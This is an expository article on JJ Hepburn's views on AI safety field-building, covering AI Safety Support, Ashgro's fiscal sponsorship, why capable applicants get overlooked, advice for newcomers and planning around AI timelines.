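# JJ Hepburn's views on AI safety field-building, funding and talent pipelines

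## Who is JJ Hepburn, and what does he think support work is for?

JJ Hepburn is a co-founder of AI Safety Support (AISS), which helped newcomers and early-career researchers into AI safety from 2020 to 2023, and the chief executive of Ashgro, a US charity that handles money and administration for AI safety projects. AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research and policy. Hepburn has mostly worked with people who do the research or want to, rather than on the research itself. He has set out his views in short posts and comments on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), and in a 2021 interview that survives as the interviewer's notes.

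Work like his is called field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or effectiveness of people working on AI safety rather than doing the research itself. Many of the people it serves are independent researchers, who work outside any university, company or institute and usually live on short grants. They have no institution to provide colleagues, a payroll department or a legal entity that can accept charitable donations. AISS tried to provide the colleagues, and Ashgro provides the payroll and legal entity through fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own.

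### AI Safety Support

Hepburn founded AISS with Linda Linsefors. Both had helped to organise similar events before, such as AI Safety Camp, where small teams of newcomers try out a research project. They put up a web page in May 2020 and registered an association in Australia that October. Linsefors announced the organisation's aims in a forum post (AI Safety Support, 2020). It would fill the gaps in the career pipeline, meaning the steps between a first interest in the subject and a paid research job, and "reduce friction" for people in what they were already trying to do. The second aim assumes that there are capable and willing people who have stalled over something small, like not knowing whom to write to, since inexpensive practical help does little for newcomers who lack ability or motivation.

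The discussion days came first, in June 2020. By November there were two a month, one timed for Europe, Africa and the Americas and the other for Asia, the Pacific and Europe. Each had a talk, an icebreaker and breakout conversations. In an early appeal for money, AI Safety Support argued that live conversation suits early-stage ideas better than blog posts and papers, which come later. The founders also took calls from anyone new to the field and tried a mentorship scheme. The field was so young that a third-year PhD student counted as senior enough to mentor. They helped grow an AI alignment Slack group that Andrei Alexandru had created, which had a channel for graduate school applications in the hope that students interested in safety might end up in the same programme. A newsletter followed. A health coach was already giving free sessions to people working on AI safety, and by December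 2021 a partnership with AI Safety Support, funded by a donation, had let the coach take on many more of them.

The last of these services was aisafety.training, a public list of AI safety courses, conferences and other events with their application deadlines, which Hepburn launched in January 2023. AISS had kept the list internally for some time and used it in free career calls. AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* (2023) gave two reasons for making it public: newcomers would depend less on word of mouth, and organisers could plan around each other's dates. Other people kept the list going after AISS ended, which is modest evidence that it was useful. Its maintainers later combined its newsletter with that of a similar site, aisafety.events (*New weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training*). AISafety.com now has separate pages for events and for training programmes,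 and its team has begun adding data including entry bar and cost (*See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*).

AISS earned no income from this work because most of the people it helped were students with little or no money, so it relied on donations and grants. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, by July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $200,000 from the Future Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds. Hepburn closed AISS in July 2023.

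### "Thinner and broader" help

Chris Leong's *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021) gives the fullest account of Hepburn's own day-to-day work. Leong summarized his conversations in bullet points, so the phrasing is more his than Hepburn's. Hepburn was meeting about two new people a week, mostly early-career researchers. He worked out who should talk to whom and introduced them, because people put off approaching a possible colleague or mentor for fear of rejection. Leong calls this lowering the activation energy, the effort it takes to start. Hepburn then followed up so that people felt accountable for what they had planned.

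Hepburn uses this method on a small scale to get people to apply for grants. He used to suggest that they apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, but they procrastinated. So he began asking them to write a draft, which didn't commit them to applying but did require them to read the form.

Leong called this "thinner and broader" help, often a piece of advice when somebody needed it. In the same set of interviews, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was doing the opposite. He was mentoring 14 people through months of reading and research, with a weekly half-hour call for each of them, and then an hour a week for the half he kept on. Hubinger thought training was the hardest part of growing the field. In his view, people need a working model of AI and its risks, and the easiest way to get one is to copy it from someone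 who has it. He thought reading was no substitute because a reader can't probe the model. Another interviewee, a funded researcher named Logan, had a similar view. He thought the main bottleneck was getting from being worried about alignment to having the right frameworks to think about it.

If they are right, there is a limit to what light support can achieve. An introduction can connect someone with a mentor, but it doesn't create more mentors or give them more hours. That isn't quite an objection to Hepburn, who was offering to help people find support, not to teach them. But it does mean that the value of his hundred conversations a year depended on how much spare time mentors had, which AISS had little control over.

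### Casual feedback for isolated researchers

AISS also tried to replace the feedback that people get from working in an office. *Enabling more feedback* was posted on the EA Forum under Hepburn's name on 10 December 2021, but Frances Lorenz is thanked in the acknowledgements for writing it. It is best read as AISS's position, which Hepburn endorsed by posting it, and not as his own writing.

The argument starts with the lunchtime conversations that researchers have in a company or a busy lab, where they talk over half-finished ideas, doubts and progress with colleagues from one day to the next. Independent researchers and some academics lack these conversations. They can circulate a draft, publish a post, write emails or book a video call, but Lorenz thought these substitutes limited and intimidating. In most of them, one person supplies the context and the other comments, which leaves little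 room to explore an idea together. Unless the calls are regular, the two people never get to know each other well enough for their conversations to improve.

AISS proposed online events of about 90 minutes. The hosts would briefly present their work and then join an open discussion, with a break halfway so that people could leave without awkwardness. If roughly the same people kept coming, they would gradually get to know each other. Because AISS would send the invitations, no researcher would have to ask strangers for a favour.

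Lorenz acknowledged the weak point, that participants provide most of the value while the hosts get most of it. A knowledgeable researcher has to believe in advance that the project is worth an evening and that the other guests will do more than ask for clarifications. The first event went well by the organisers' account. One participant was "hungry for discussions" after too little contact with other safety people, while another couldn't attend regularly because of the time. Lorenz said that one event and two reactions weren't enough to tell which reaction was typical. None of the comments under the post addressed why experts would come. One reader recommended separate rooms for separate topics and a moderator who picks the questioners and cuts people off, and another suggested posting the piece on LessWrong too.

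### What Ashgro does for a project

Hepburn needed fiscal sponsorship before he began selling it. At the time of its early appeal, AI Safety Support was looking for a sponsor because two donors, one in Canada and one in the US, had pledged money on the condition that it was tax-deductible. By November 2020, Rethink Charity was taking tax-deductible donations on its behalf.

Ashgro dates from 2022. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of US nonprofits, gives its president and chief executive as Jason Hepburn, and reproduces two mission statements. One is very close to AISS's purpose: support for anyone who wants to contribute to AI safety, mainly new and aspiring researchers. The 2024 version is about operating projects that work towards AI alignment. The two organisations overlapped for a while, and AISS appears among Ashgro's own projects in the 2023 filing. (Anyone looking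 the charity up may be puzzled to find its tax number under the name Sangro Inc. at Charity Navigator.)

Projects need a sponsor because many private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors direct gifts to charities) will pay only a public charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and setting one up is slow and expensive. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe the usual solution, in which the project legally becomes a project of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Funders then pay Ashgro, which keeps a fee, typically 5% to 10% of the project's revenue depending on size, staff numbers and complexity. Ashgro handles accounting, tax and legal compliance, and project leaders can check their remaining funds in an online portal. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, from Convergence Analysis, another charity offering the service, adds that the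 sponsor oversees spending to make sure it serves a charitable purpose, which matters to the tax authorities.

AI Safety Camp, the programme Hepburn and Linsefors had worked on before AISS, is now an Ashgro client. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends a $200,000 grant for the camp, more than half conditional on matching donations, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. At the published rates, Ashgro would keep $10,000 to $20,000 of the full sum. Seven recommendations in that round, totalling about $1.3 million, named Ashgro as sole recipient. One was for Alignment Ecosystem Development, the volunteer community that worked on aisafety.training.

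Ashgro can't back candidates for office and can do only a little to influence legislation, and project staff still pay income tax on their salaries. It suits small or temporary work, such as a lone researcher with a grant or a new five-person policy group.

Ashgro's advert for an operations associate gives the best picture of the daily work. The simplest tasks include filling in email templates, uploading a monthly invoice to a procurement platform and transferring money to prize winners. Harder ones include invoicing the UK government and answering project staff's questions about which expenses are allowed. The hardest include working out how to withhold tax on prize payments, or why deposits from a set of grants have stopped arriving and how the project will cover its costs until they resume.

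### The case for operations work

Hepburn has never made a developed public argument for a career in support work. His longest run of forum comments, collected under his *Uncommon career advice*, is about job applications and funding. One of his LessWrong comments lists questions for people employed at organisations. Two are about the boring and frustrating parts of the job, but the list doesn't argue for doing the work. The closest thing to a pitch is the advert's title, which is a question about whether the reader wants "a single job to serve many AI safety projects". The title isn't clearly his, since it also appears on the profile of rmoehn, an operations associate at Ashgro.

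His choice of work suggests a more definite view. He has spent years doing other people's accounts, so he presumably believes that researchers who handle their own administration lose time and grants worth more than 5% to 10% of their budgets, and that one shared team does it better than a dozen beginners. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* explicitly makes a related argument, that a good sponsor or operations provider makes it easier to start an organization and that too few would-be founders know such services exist.

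Recent evidence mostly suggests that AI safety organisations are short of operations people, though much of it comes from one source, the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Its *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) called operations and management roles neglected, because working on a problem directly sounds more exciting. 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that when the charity surveys organisations it considers impactful about their biggest talent bottlenecks, many name operations, in which he included management, HR, accounting, hiring and finding offices. He gave no figures. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says the posts that fast-growing organisations struggle to fill are senior ones, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and recruiting lead.

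*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* gives a different picture, from the applicant's side. It describes people having to work for free to get work, and questions whether the public writing expected of newcomers is a sensible use of an operations specialist's time. This is one person's account, and partly hearsay, but it fits with the career review if there is a shortage of experienced managers but not of willing beginners.

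That split matters for Ashgro, which offers only part of what the organisations say they lack. It can handle payroll, bookkeeping and compliance for a small group, partly with junior staff who need no legal or financial background and learn on the job. It doesn't supply a chief of staff, or anyone to decide what a growing organisation should do next. The junior work is also the most exposed to automation. 80,000 Hours expects AI to take over more work and demand for experienced managers to rise as a result, and filling in email templates is an obvious task to automate.

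### Measuring what the help achieves

AISS set out to help people do what they were already trying to do, so it is very hard to tell how much credit it deserves. Someone who met Hepburn in 2021 and had a research post by 2023 might have got there anyway, perhaps a few months later. Measuring the difference he made would take a comparison group, or at least a systematic follow-up of the people he spoke to. The existing evidence is participants' opinions, which are weaker evidence because people tend to rate something well when they got it free from a person they like. According to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, which summarises the 2023 tax filing, participants in the AISS health programme considered it a success, and it ended because the money ran out.

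Ashgro's numbers are firmer, but they don't measure its impact. According to Siviq, its revenue rose from about $2.1 million in 2023 to $4.24 million in 2024. Most of that is other people's grants passing through Ashgro. Of its $3.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, $2.9 million carried donor restrictions. On Ashgro's home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AI Safety Info, an educational site, credits Ashgro with making the project possible, and the director of the research group Timaeus praises its knowledge and responsiveness. These are satisfied customers quoted by the company itself, so their praise doesn't show how many projects would have found another way without Ashgro.

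Ashgro faces one test that AISS never did, because its clients pay. Some may be paying only for the legal status that their funders require, but they can choose where to buy it. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund routed money for other small projects through Lightcone Infrastructure, Players Philanthropy Fund, Rethink Priorities and several others, so a project that found Ashgro slow or expensive could try one of those.

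## Why does he think capable people fail to find a place in the field?

According to Leong's notes in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Hepburn suggested in 2021 asking the major AI safety organisations why they weren't twice as big, and continuing to ask whatever they answered. He suspected that money wasn't the limit. He wondered whether some causes were structural, and mentioned that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre, was inside Oxford University. He also thought the problem might be telling who would make a good researcher, and most of what he has said on the subject since is about that.

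### How good applicants lose out

Assessing a person properly is expensive and slow, and reviewers have to be able to justify the people they hire. Hepburn thought reviewers worry more about making a bad hire than about rejecting a good researcher, because everyone can see a bad hire but nobody at the organisation learns that a rejected candidate was good. They fall back on signals that are quick to check, such as a PhD, and some people never apply because the advert demands one.

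Hepburn describes other people as capable, but "unassessably so". Someone who has spent years reading alignment arguments on LessWrong may understand the problem well, but can't put that on an application. The usual way to become assessable was to get an undergraduate degree, then a master's in machine learning, then a PhD.

Each rejection also weakens the next application, because selectors look at what an applicant has already won. Someone who narrowly misses a prestigious place has less to show at the next level. Hepburn's example was the person who comes 53rd when there are 50 places, who is probably about as good as the person who came 50th but can't list the place on their CV. He added that people sometimes get only one chance to succeed.

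Ben West describes an exception in *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned down a candidate for a job, but West endorsed them based on what he had learned while hiring, and the Long-Term Future Fund then gave them a grant to build up their skills. This required West to be willing to vouch for someone he had just rejected.

The person in 53rd place would lose out even if the reviewers had ranked everyone perfectly. So Hepburn describes two separate problems, poor assessment and too few places, and fixing one may not help with the other.

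### The argument of "The Application is not the Applicant"

Hepburn made his case about assessment in *The Application is not the Applicant* (2022), a short EA Forum post. AI Safety Support had been hiring the year before, and had offered a conversation to everyone who didn't reach the interview stage. He wrote that some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had shown who they were. According to Leong's notes, one applicant had written that they belonged to a group they had founded, and another had left out details because they assumed Hepburn would Google them.

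Hepburn thinks capable people are turned away because reviewers have an incentive for high precision but not for high recall. Precision is the share of accepted people who are good, and recall is the share of good people who are accepted. Reviewers are held responsible only for the people they accept, so a rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, 200 of them would do well, and reviewers fill every place from those 200. Precision is then 100% and recall is 25%. Of the 950 rejected applicants, 150 (about 16%) would have done well, compared with 20% of all applicants, so someone who knows only that they were rejected has little reason to think less of themselves.

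Reviewers are also short of time, because applications increase faster than an organisation's capacity to review them. In the early stages, reviewers therefore look for reasons to reject. Hepburn told applicants to assume that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy", and admitted that he had often rejected people whose answers gave him too little to judge. In his experience, applications undersold people far more often than they exaggerated. He therefore wrote "Your application was not" instead of "You were not" in his own rejections. Richard Möhn later recommended a similar formula, "You didn't demonstrate", followed by the skill. Hepburn thought the same caution applied to grants, because the project someone describes after failing to get funding may differ from the one in their application.

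The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from one employer's experience, without numbers. Hepburn judged the overlooked candidates by talking to them, which is also an imperfect test, and nobody gave them the job to see whether they could do it.

A commenter pointed out that the post treats the review process as an "immutable reality" to which applicants should adapt, though the commenter thought this suited its purpose. The limitation matters more for the field as a whole, because if there are 50 places and the 53rd applicant writes a better application, they take someone else's place. Better applications put more people to work only where organisations would otherwise leave jobs empty.

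Linda Linsefors, his co-founder, made much the same observation but drew the opposite practical conclusion. In *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* (2023), she argued that applications carry very little information, so it is hubris to put much effort into refining selection. In her view, a more accurate process makes more work for everyone and ends with the same number of successful applicants. She would rather make room for more people, and she liked the idea of giving smaller grants to more of them. Joseph Lemien objected that employers can do better if they decide which traits predict success and then measure those. Linsefors conceded that this was possible when hiring for a specific role, and said she had been thinking more of research programmes and grants.

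### Credentials as a cheap test

A reader of Leong's interviews asked whom Hepburn had meant by his remark about degrees. The reader wrote that it might be reasonable for a machine learning team, but "totally insane" as a test of who should be fed and housed while working on problems nobody yet knows how to approach. In a reply collected in *All of JJ Hepburn's Comments + Replies*, Hepburn said he wasn't sure what he had been trying to say, but listed some related beliefs. He didn't think a PhD was necessary, and said university credentials were not the filter for this work and shouldn't be. He also believed that people are often more competent than they can show, that universities are a very inefficient way to gain or prove competence, and that reviewers use credentials because they are easy to assess and universally understood.

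He ended by calling credentials "often necessary but rarely sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they aren't the filter. He may have meant that a degree gets an application read but doesn't determine whether it succeeds.

The reader replied that the damage starts before anyone applies. Young people might take on the hardest problems if they believed that money would turn up somehow, but a funder that uses credentials as a signal at all tells them that it won't pay for anything strange. The reader wanted funders to be readier to reject people with a PhD and boring ideas, and to say why. This is a good objection to credentials, but it doesn't solve Hepburn's cost problem, since somebody still has to read the strange proposals and work out which are good.

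### A lower bar, at a distance

Hepburn also considered funding researchers below the usual standard. He thought the field would need to isolate them so that they didn't pull the community down, perhaps by having them work from home or in a separate office. He compared this to universities reserving one floor of the library for graduate students because the undergraduates are messing around. AI Safety Camp was already close to this arrangement, since its participants were fairly isolated apart from their contact with mentors. He warned against reading too much into anyone's results there, because a good person can end up on a weak team or a doomed project.

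One of Leong's anonymous interviewees thought the worry about quality was misplaced, because removing the worst 5% of alignment researchers would remove about ten people. The interviewee thought the bigger problem was how few people worked on alignment at all. *AI safety undervalues founders* accepts that fast growth could bring in weaker people, but argues that high standards for research grants and second-stage programmes can maintain quality at later stages, which would make a separate office unnecessary.

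Separation also has a drawback that Hepburn's notes don't mention. If newcomers learn by copying the thinking of someone experienced, as Evan Hubinger told Leong, the people below the bar need that contact more than anyone. They also need it to get hired. At the end of 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors. They most trusted having worked with a candidate themselves, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who had. A researcher working alone at home could improve a great deal and still have no one who could vouch for them.

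A more promising form of the idea is a part-time programme that is easier to enter but still provides a mentor. In autumn 2025, SPAR, which runs mentored research projects, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Mentors judge each application separately, so applying to more projects gives a person more chances, although those who do so may also be keener or better prepared.

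### What newcomers said they needed in 2021

AI Safety Support surveyed newcomers in early 2021 with its AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey. It spread the survey as widely as it could, and Linsefors estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The respondents were therefore interested people, many of whom had perhaps never applied for anything. No total has been published, but *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later broke down the answers by occupation. The breakdown of what would help covered 89 respondents from industry and 31 from academia. Those in industry asked more for jobs, internships, fellowships and things with signalling value, and were more concerned about funding. The academics wanted reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas.

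The interest in signalling fits Hepburn's diagnosis. The interest in funding doesn't contradict it, because an organisation can have money to spare while people outside it have none. The survey also found an obstacle unrelated to selection. Linsefors recalled that a substantial share of respondents didn't know that the help they wanted already existed. She no longer remembered the figure, but guessed it was between 20% and 70%.

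Her replies to individual requests, in *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* (2021), show how little there was to offer. When someone asked what qualifications employers look for, she answered that no one knows exactly what a safety researcher needs to know, that the most important thing was to have one's own research ideas, and that even internships often required a proposal. Someone else wanted a stepping stone with lower educational requirements. She replied, "This is exactly what a PhD is," and also suggested a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. So Hepburn's own organisation was sending people towards the route he thought very inefficient, because there were few others.

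### Hobbhahn's answer: nowhere to put them

Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, when he wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He thought the applicants in Apollo's hiring round at the time could staff a handful of new organisations, and he guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He had no solid method for this guess, which he based on his own hiring, rejections elsewhere that he thought mistaken, and conversations with other people who were hiring.

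Hobbhahn agrees with Hepburn that the field wastes able people, but he blames a lack of places for them to work. He had read the applications and thought the applicants good enough, but they needed an organisation with room for them, and better ways of assessing people wouldn't have created one. Existing organisations grew too slowly, so he wanted new ones, even if more than half of them failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety at all. He answered the objection that mentors were the real shortage by saying that plenty of fairly junior people could mentor if they had somewhere to do it.

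A commenter who had talked to people at several organisations gave the most direct answer to Hepburn's original question of why these organisations don't double in size. The commenter said growth is harder than it looks, because larger organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and their separate teams share a reputation.

Hobbhahn thought the field was underfunded by 2023, partly because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, then a major funder, replied that it wanted to spend more on AI safety but had too few staff to evaluate proposals. She was the only person there focused mainly on funding technical research. Open Philanthropy therefore faced the same assessment problem that Hepburn describes.

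The comments on Hobbhahn's post also include a case that fits Hepburn's theory better than Hobbhahn's. Many organisations had rejected Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine learning engineer who had led a team and then spent about a year and a half on independent alignment research. Helm-Burger described this background in a comment, linked to a recorded talk, and later added that the comment had led to a good position, which the applications had not.

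### Applicants and places in 2025 and 2026

There are now far more places and far more people who want them. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, about 120 received offers and 108 accepted. This was the fellowship's largest cohort yet, with 100 mentors, so adding a fellow means adding almost one mentor. Pivotal, another fellowship, reports an acceptance rate of roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a commenter on that post guesses that acceptance rates across the field have stayed largely constant for about two years because capacity has kept up with interest.

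What happens after the fellowships is less clear. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people have published on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) counted more than 300 AI safety roles on its job board in September 2025, and said that many contributors don't need ten years of experience. A job board shows only the vacancies open at one moment, so these figures don't give a ratio of fellows to jobs, but they help explain why employers can be choosy. Hobbhahn had hoped that at least half of MATS fellows would find work immediately. MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, though that includes people who took years to get there.

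Teichman's interviews for MATS support Hepburn's claim that organisations fear bad hires, and give a better reason for the fear. Even when funding is available, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. A bad hire uses up some of that supervision time, so organisations choose people who need little of it. Credentials matter less in this account than in Hepburn's, and trusted references have taken over much of their role. These references may be even harder for an outsider to get, since no university offers them.

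Experienced people run into the same caution. In interviews from 2026, 18 professionals trying to enter the field described slow and wary hiring, in one case eight stages over eight months. Many had well over a decade of experience elsewhere. Some had met employers who explicitly preferred leaving a job empty to risking the wrong person. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single role. Employers also described candidates with impressive CVs who did badly in work trials, and one with a less obvious background who excelled, much as Hepburn would have predicted. His observation that applicants rarely exaggerate is less true now. Recruiters see CVs tailored so closely to the advert that they can't be genuine, and some of these applicants can't discuss the experience they list.

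A shortage of places can't fully explain why capable people fail to find one. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and jobs for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. Either those applicants aren't good enough, or reviewers are missing the ones who are. Hepburn's diagnosis is most useful in these cases, because better assessment could put more people to work.

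MATS has tried to make assessment cheaper by using language models for the early stages. For its empirical research track, the score was 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills, with the research score first multiplied by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6 according to how closely the applicant's experience matched the projects they wanted. This lowers the scores of applicants with unusual backgrounds. Someone with full marks but a 0.6 multiplier for distant experience would get 0.80, the same as someone with directly relevant experience and 80% on everything. The formula has no term for a degree, though degrees may influence the marks that go into it.

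Programmes still serve the person in 53rd place badly. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compared rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that many send the same letter to near misses as to everyone else they reject. The training programme ML4Good is an exception. It has seven versions of its letter, including one that puts near misses on a waiting list. Nobody knows how many good people the field loses this way. An audit described on the EA Forum found that none of 17 AI safety talent programmes had published any follow-up of the applicants they rejected. Some people do apply again, including 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to MATS in summer 2026.

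## What does he advise people who want to enter the field?

Programmes turn most applicants away, so newcomers need a way to make progress without a place on one. Hepburn published his main advice on the EA Forum in July 2021, for people who have time and motivation but no mentor, lab or computing power. He thought too many of them were putting off research until they had learned enough maths and programming, and he told them to start a project straight away.

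In *AI safety starter pack* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn recommended the post, "Getting started independently in AI safety", and thanked Hepburn for feedback. Hobbhahn's account of his own start fits Hepburn's diagnosis. He had lacked confidence more than resources or money, and half-believed that he wasn't up to the task or should wait until he could give it his full attention.

### Starting before you feel ready

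Hepburn would start by reading papers and posts from the field "with the intention of getting distracted", following anything that looks more interesting than the next item on the reading list. He advises against taking notes or writing summaries, since there is no exam and the paper will still be there later. Instead, he would write down questions about whatever is missing, unclear or apparently wrong, then look for answers in the references. If nobody has explained a point clearly, explaining it is already a small and useful project.

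Some questions never get beyond one line, while others grow into a page of ideas and possible experiments. Hepburn advises people to work on the one they can't stop thinking about, even if they suspect nobody else will care, because a project that interests them is harder to find than one that interests everyone else. They can learn each technique when the project needs it, which he calls just-in-time learning.

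Hepburn compares spending six months studying maths or programming with spending six months on a research project that fails. The student produces nothing that other people want, because countless students have already written the same sorting algorithm. The failed project also produces nothing, so the field is no worse off, but the person who attempted it has practised planning and managing research and will probably do better next time.

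This overlooks that six months of maths may also improve the next project, so the comparison should be whether maths or a project teaches more per month. Hepburn's evidence is his own experience. He had read machine learning papers and thought he understood them, until he needed one of the techniques and had a lot of trouble implementing it. That is a good reason to distrust reading on its own, but beginners learn much less from a failed project if they can't work out why it failed.

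### Beginners who don't know they are lost

A commenter raised a similar problem. Some people don't feel held back enough, the commenter wrote, and asked how anyone can tell which group they are in. The example was a project in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error using rewards. A beginner might do better to take the introductory course Spinning Up in Deep RL first.

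The commenter doubted another reader's suggestion that the beginner would soon realise they were out of their depth and go back to the course. Beginners hear that machine learning is an art of turning knobs until something works, so a broken experiment may look normal to them. The algorithm might silently cap the rewards, making their careful reward design useless. They may not know there is a dashboard for monitoring training. A good course covers these things in the right order.

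Hepburn agreed that this was tricky and compared advice to medication. Some medication suits almost everyone, some should come only from a professional who knows the patient, and a person may need to try several kinds. He would still recommend the harder option by default to anyone unsure. They could start the reinforcement learning project and fall back on the course if the project proved too difficult.

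That doesn't answer the objection. Beginners can fall back on the course only if they notice that the project is going wrong, and the commenter's point was that they may not. The next reply in the thread referred Hepburn back to that point. His comparison with medication is more useful, but in making it he concedes that a general post can't tell readers which group they belong to. They need somebody to look at their work, and Hepburn did offer a call to anyone who wanted one.

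Reproducing a published result is a safer way to follow his advice. Hepburn told another commenter that this was a great way to learn. An advantage he didn't mention is that beginners can compare their result with the published one, so they know they have a problem to investigate if the two differ. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a practitioner's guide, also suggests replicating a paper and seeing what problems emerge, though it warns that machine learning researchers often overstate their results. Keeping the first projects short also helps, because a hidden mistake then wastes a week instead of half a year.

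### Applying as a skill

Hepburn's *Uncommon career advice* treats applying as a skill that people can practise. He recommends reading guides written for hiring managers, which he thinks can be much more helpful than guides for applicants, presumably because they describe what reviewers look for. He believes able people often lose out by failing to demonstrate it.

He also wants people to apply more often. Some hold back because they expect a rejection and would rather spend the time getting better at their field. Hepburn thinks a few hours on an application will probably help them more than a few more hours of study.

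His most practical suggestion is to draft job applications years early. Even a first-year undergraduate can find a job they might want one day and try to fill in the form. Suppose a second-year computer science student does this for a research engineer post. The form asks for a link to her code, a description of an experiment she has run on a language model, and the names of two people who have supervised her research. She can link only to coursework and has no answer to the other two questions. Another online course wouldn't improve any of her answers, so she decides to reproduce a paper over the summer and publish the code, then use it to apply for a mentored project, where the mentor could become a reference.

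Early drafts do go out of date. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. A student who plans around today's advert may be preparing for a job that won't exist, so she should give more weight to gaps likely to matter in any job, such as the missing references.

### The cost of applying more

Hepburn acknowledges that rejections hurt, and that some people are especially sensitive to them. He points out that people can practise applying without submitting anything. They then don't get the reviewer's decision, but that is often a small loss because a standard rejection letter gives no reasons. Hobbhahn wrote in 2022 that even a rejection is useful feedback, but a friend who has hired people could say more about the draft.

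*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, from late 2025, gives nearly the opposite advice. Its author spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that applying was training in how to look competent. The post recommends choosing a risk, finding people already working on it, and offering them specific help for free. This is close to Hepburn's 2021 advice, except that someone else already wants the work done.

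The post also supports his view of failed projects. A contributor called plex would rather take on someone who has spent a few months trying to build useful things, even if the projects went nowhere, than someone who has spent those months on applications. plex once handed over an organisation, Alignment Ecosystem Development, to a volunteer who had been helping competently.

Drafting an application without submitting it also avoids adding to reviewers' work. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* thought that evaluating applications had already become a bottleneck.

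Working for free takes savings and time. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is explicitly for people with a financial safety net, and one commenter recommended having at least six months more savings than they plan to use. Hepburn assumes in his 2021 post that the reader has time, but people with children or debts often can't spare six months. They might manage the four to eight hours a week that another commenter suggested.

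Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, tried something similar and described it in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. She treated her paid work as a side project for six months while she redesigned the events page of AISafety.com and rebuilt another organisation's website. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no confirmed paid work. One reader wondered whether the field was selecting for people who can afford long periods of uncertainty.

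### Working back from an early deadline

Hepburn gave another reason for urgency in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2021. He argued that even a distant forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, can leave little time to prepare. His example uses a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051, numbers he chose for ease of demonstration and not as his own forecast.

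Planning to finish in 2051 would leave a large chance of being too late, so he took 2036 as the deadline. He allowed five years to turn an idea on a whiteboard into something in use, which meant having the idea by 2031. Projects usually overrun, so he halved the remaining time and arrived at 2026. If the work then took twice as long as planned, the solution would still be in use by 2036. Even with a 2051 median, this left about 52 months, so anyone who meant to study before doing research couldn't study for long.

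A commenter doubted that anyone would trust a solution written in 2026 for a system built in 2050. They argued that researchers would have to keep adapting the theory as models grew, and that the work is harder while models are small. Hepburn replied that his plan finished in 2036 and that the numbers were only illustrative. His reply corrects the date, but some experiments still can't be run until the systems exist. A different comment, closer to his advice for newcomers, suggested that people might learn nearly as much from working on a five-year alignment plan as from concentrating on learning.

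The method also ignores how much a particular person could do by the early date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, recommends considering both how likely each scenario is and how much impact someone could have in it. A student who was 18 in 2021 might have achieved little by 2026 but a lot by 2036, so a longer education could have been the better choice. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody can predict the date precisely, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how the field divides its work than for one person's plans.

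Career advisers have come to a similar view. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, Benjamin Todd sets out scenarios from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence today. Hepburn's calculation is still a good reason not to treat the median as a deadline.

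### What employers ask for now

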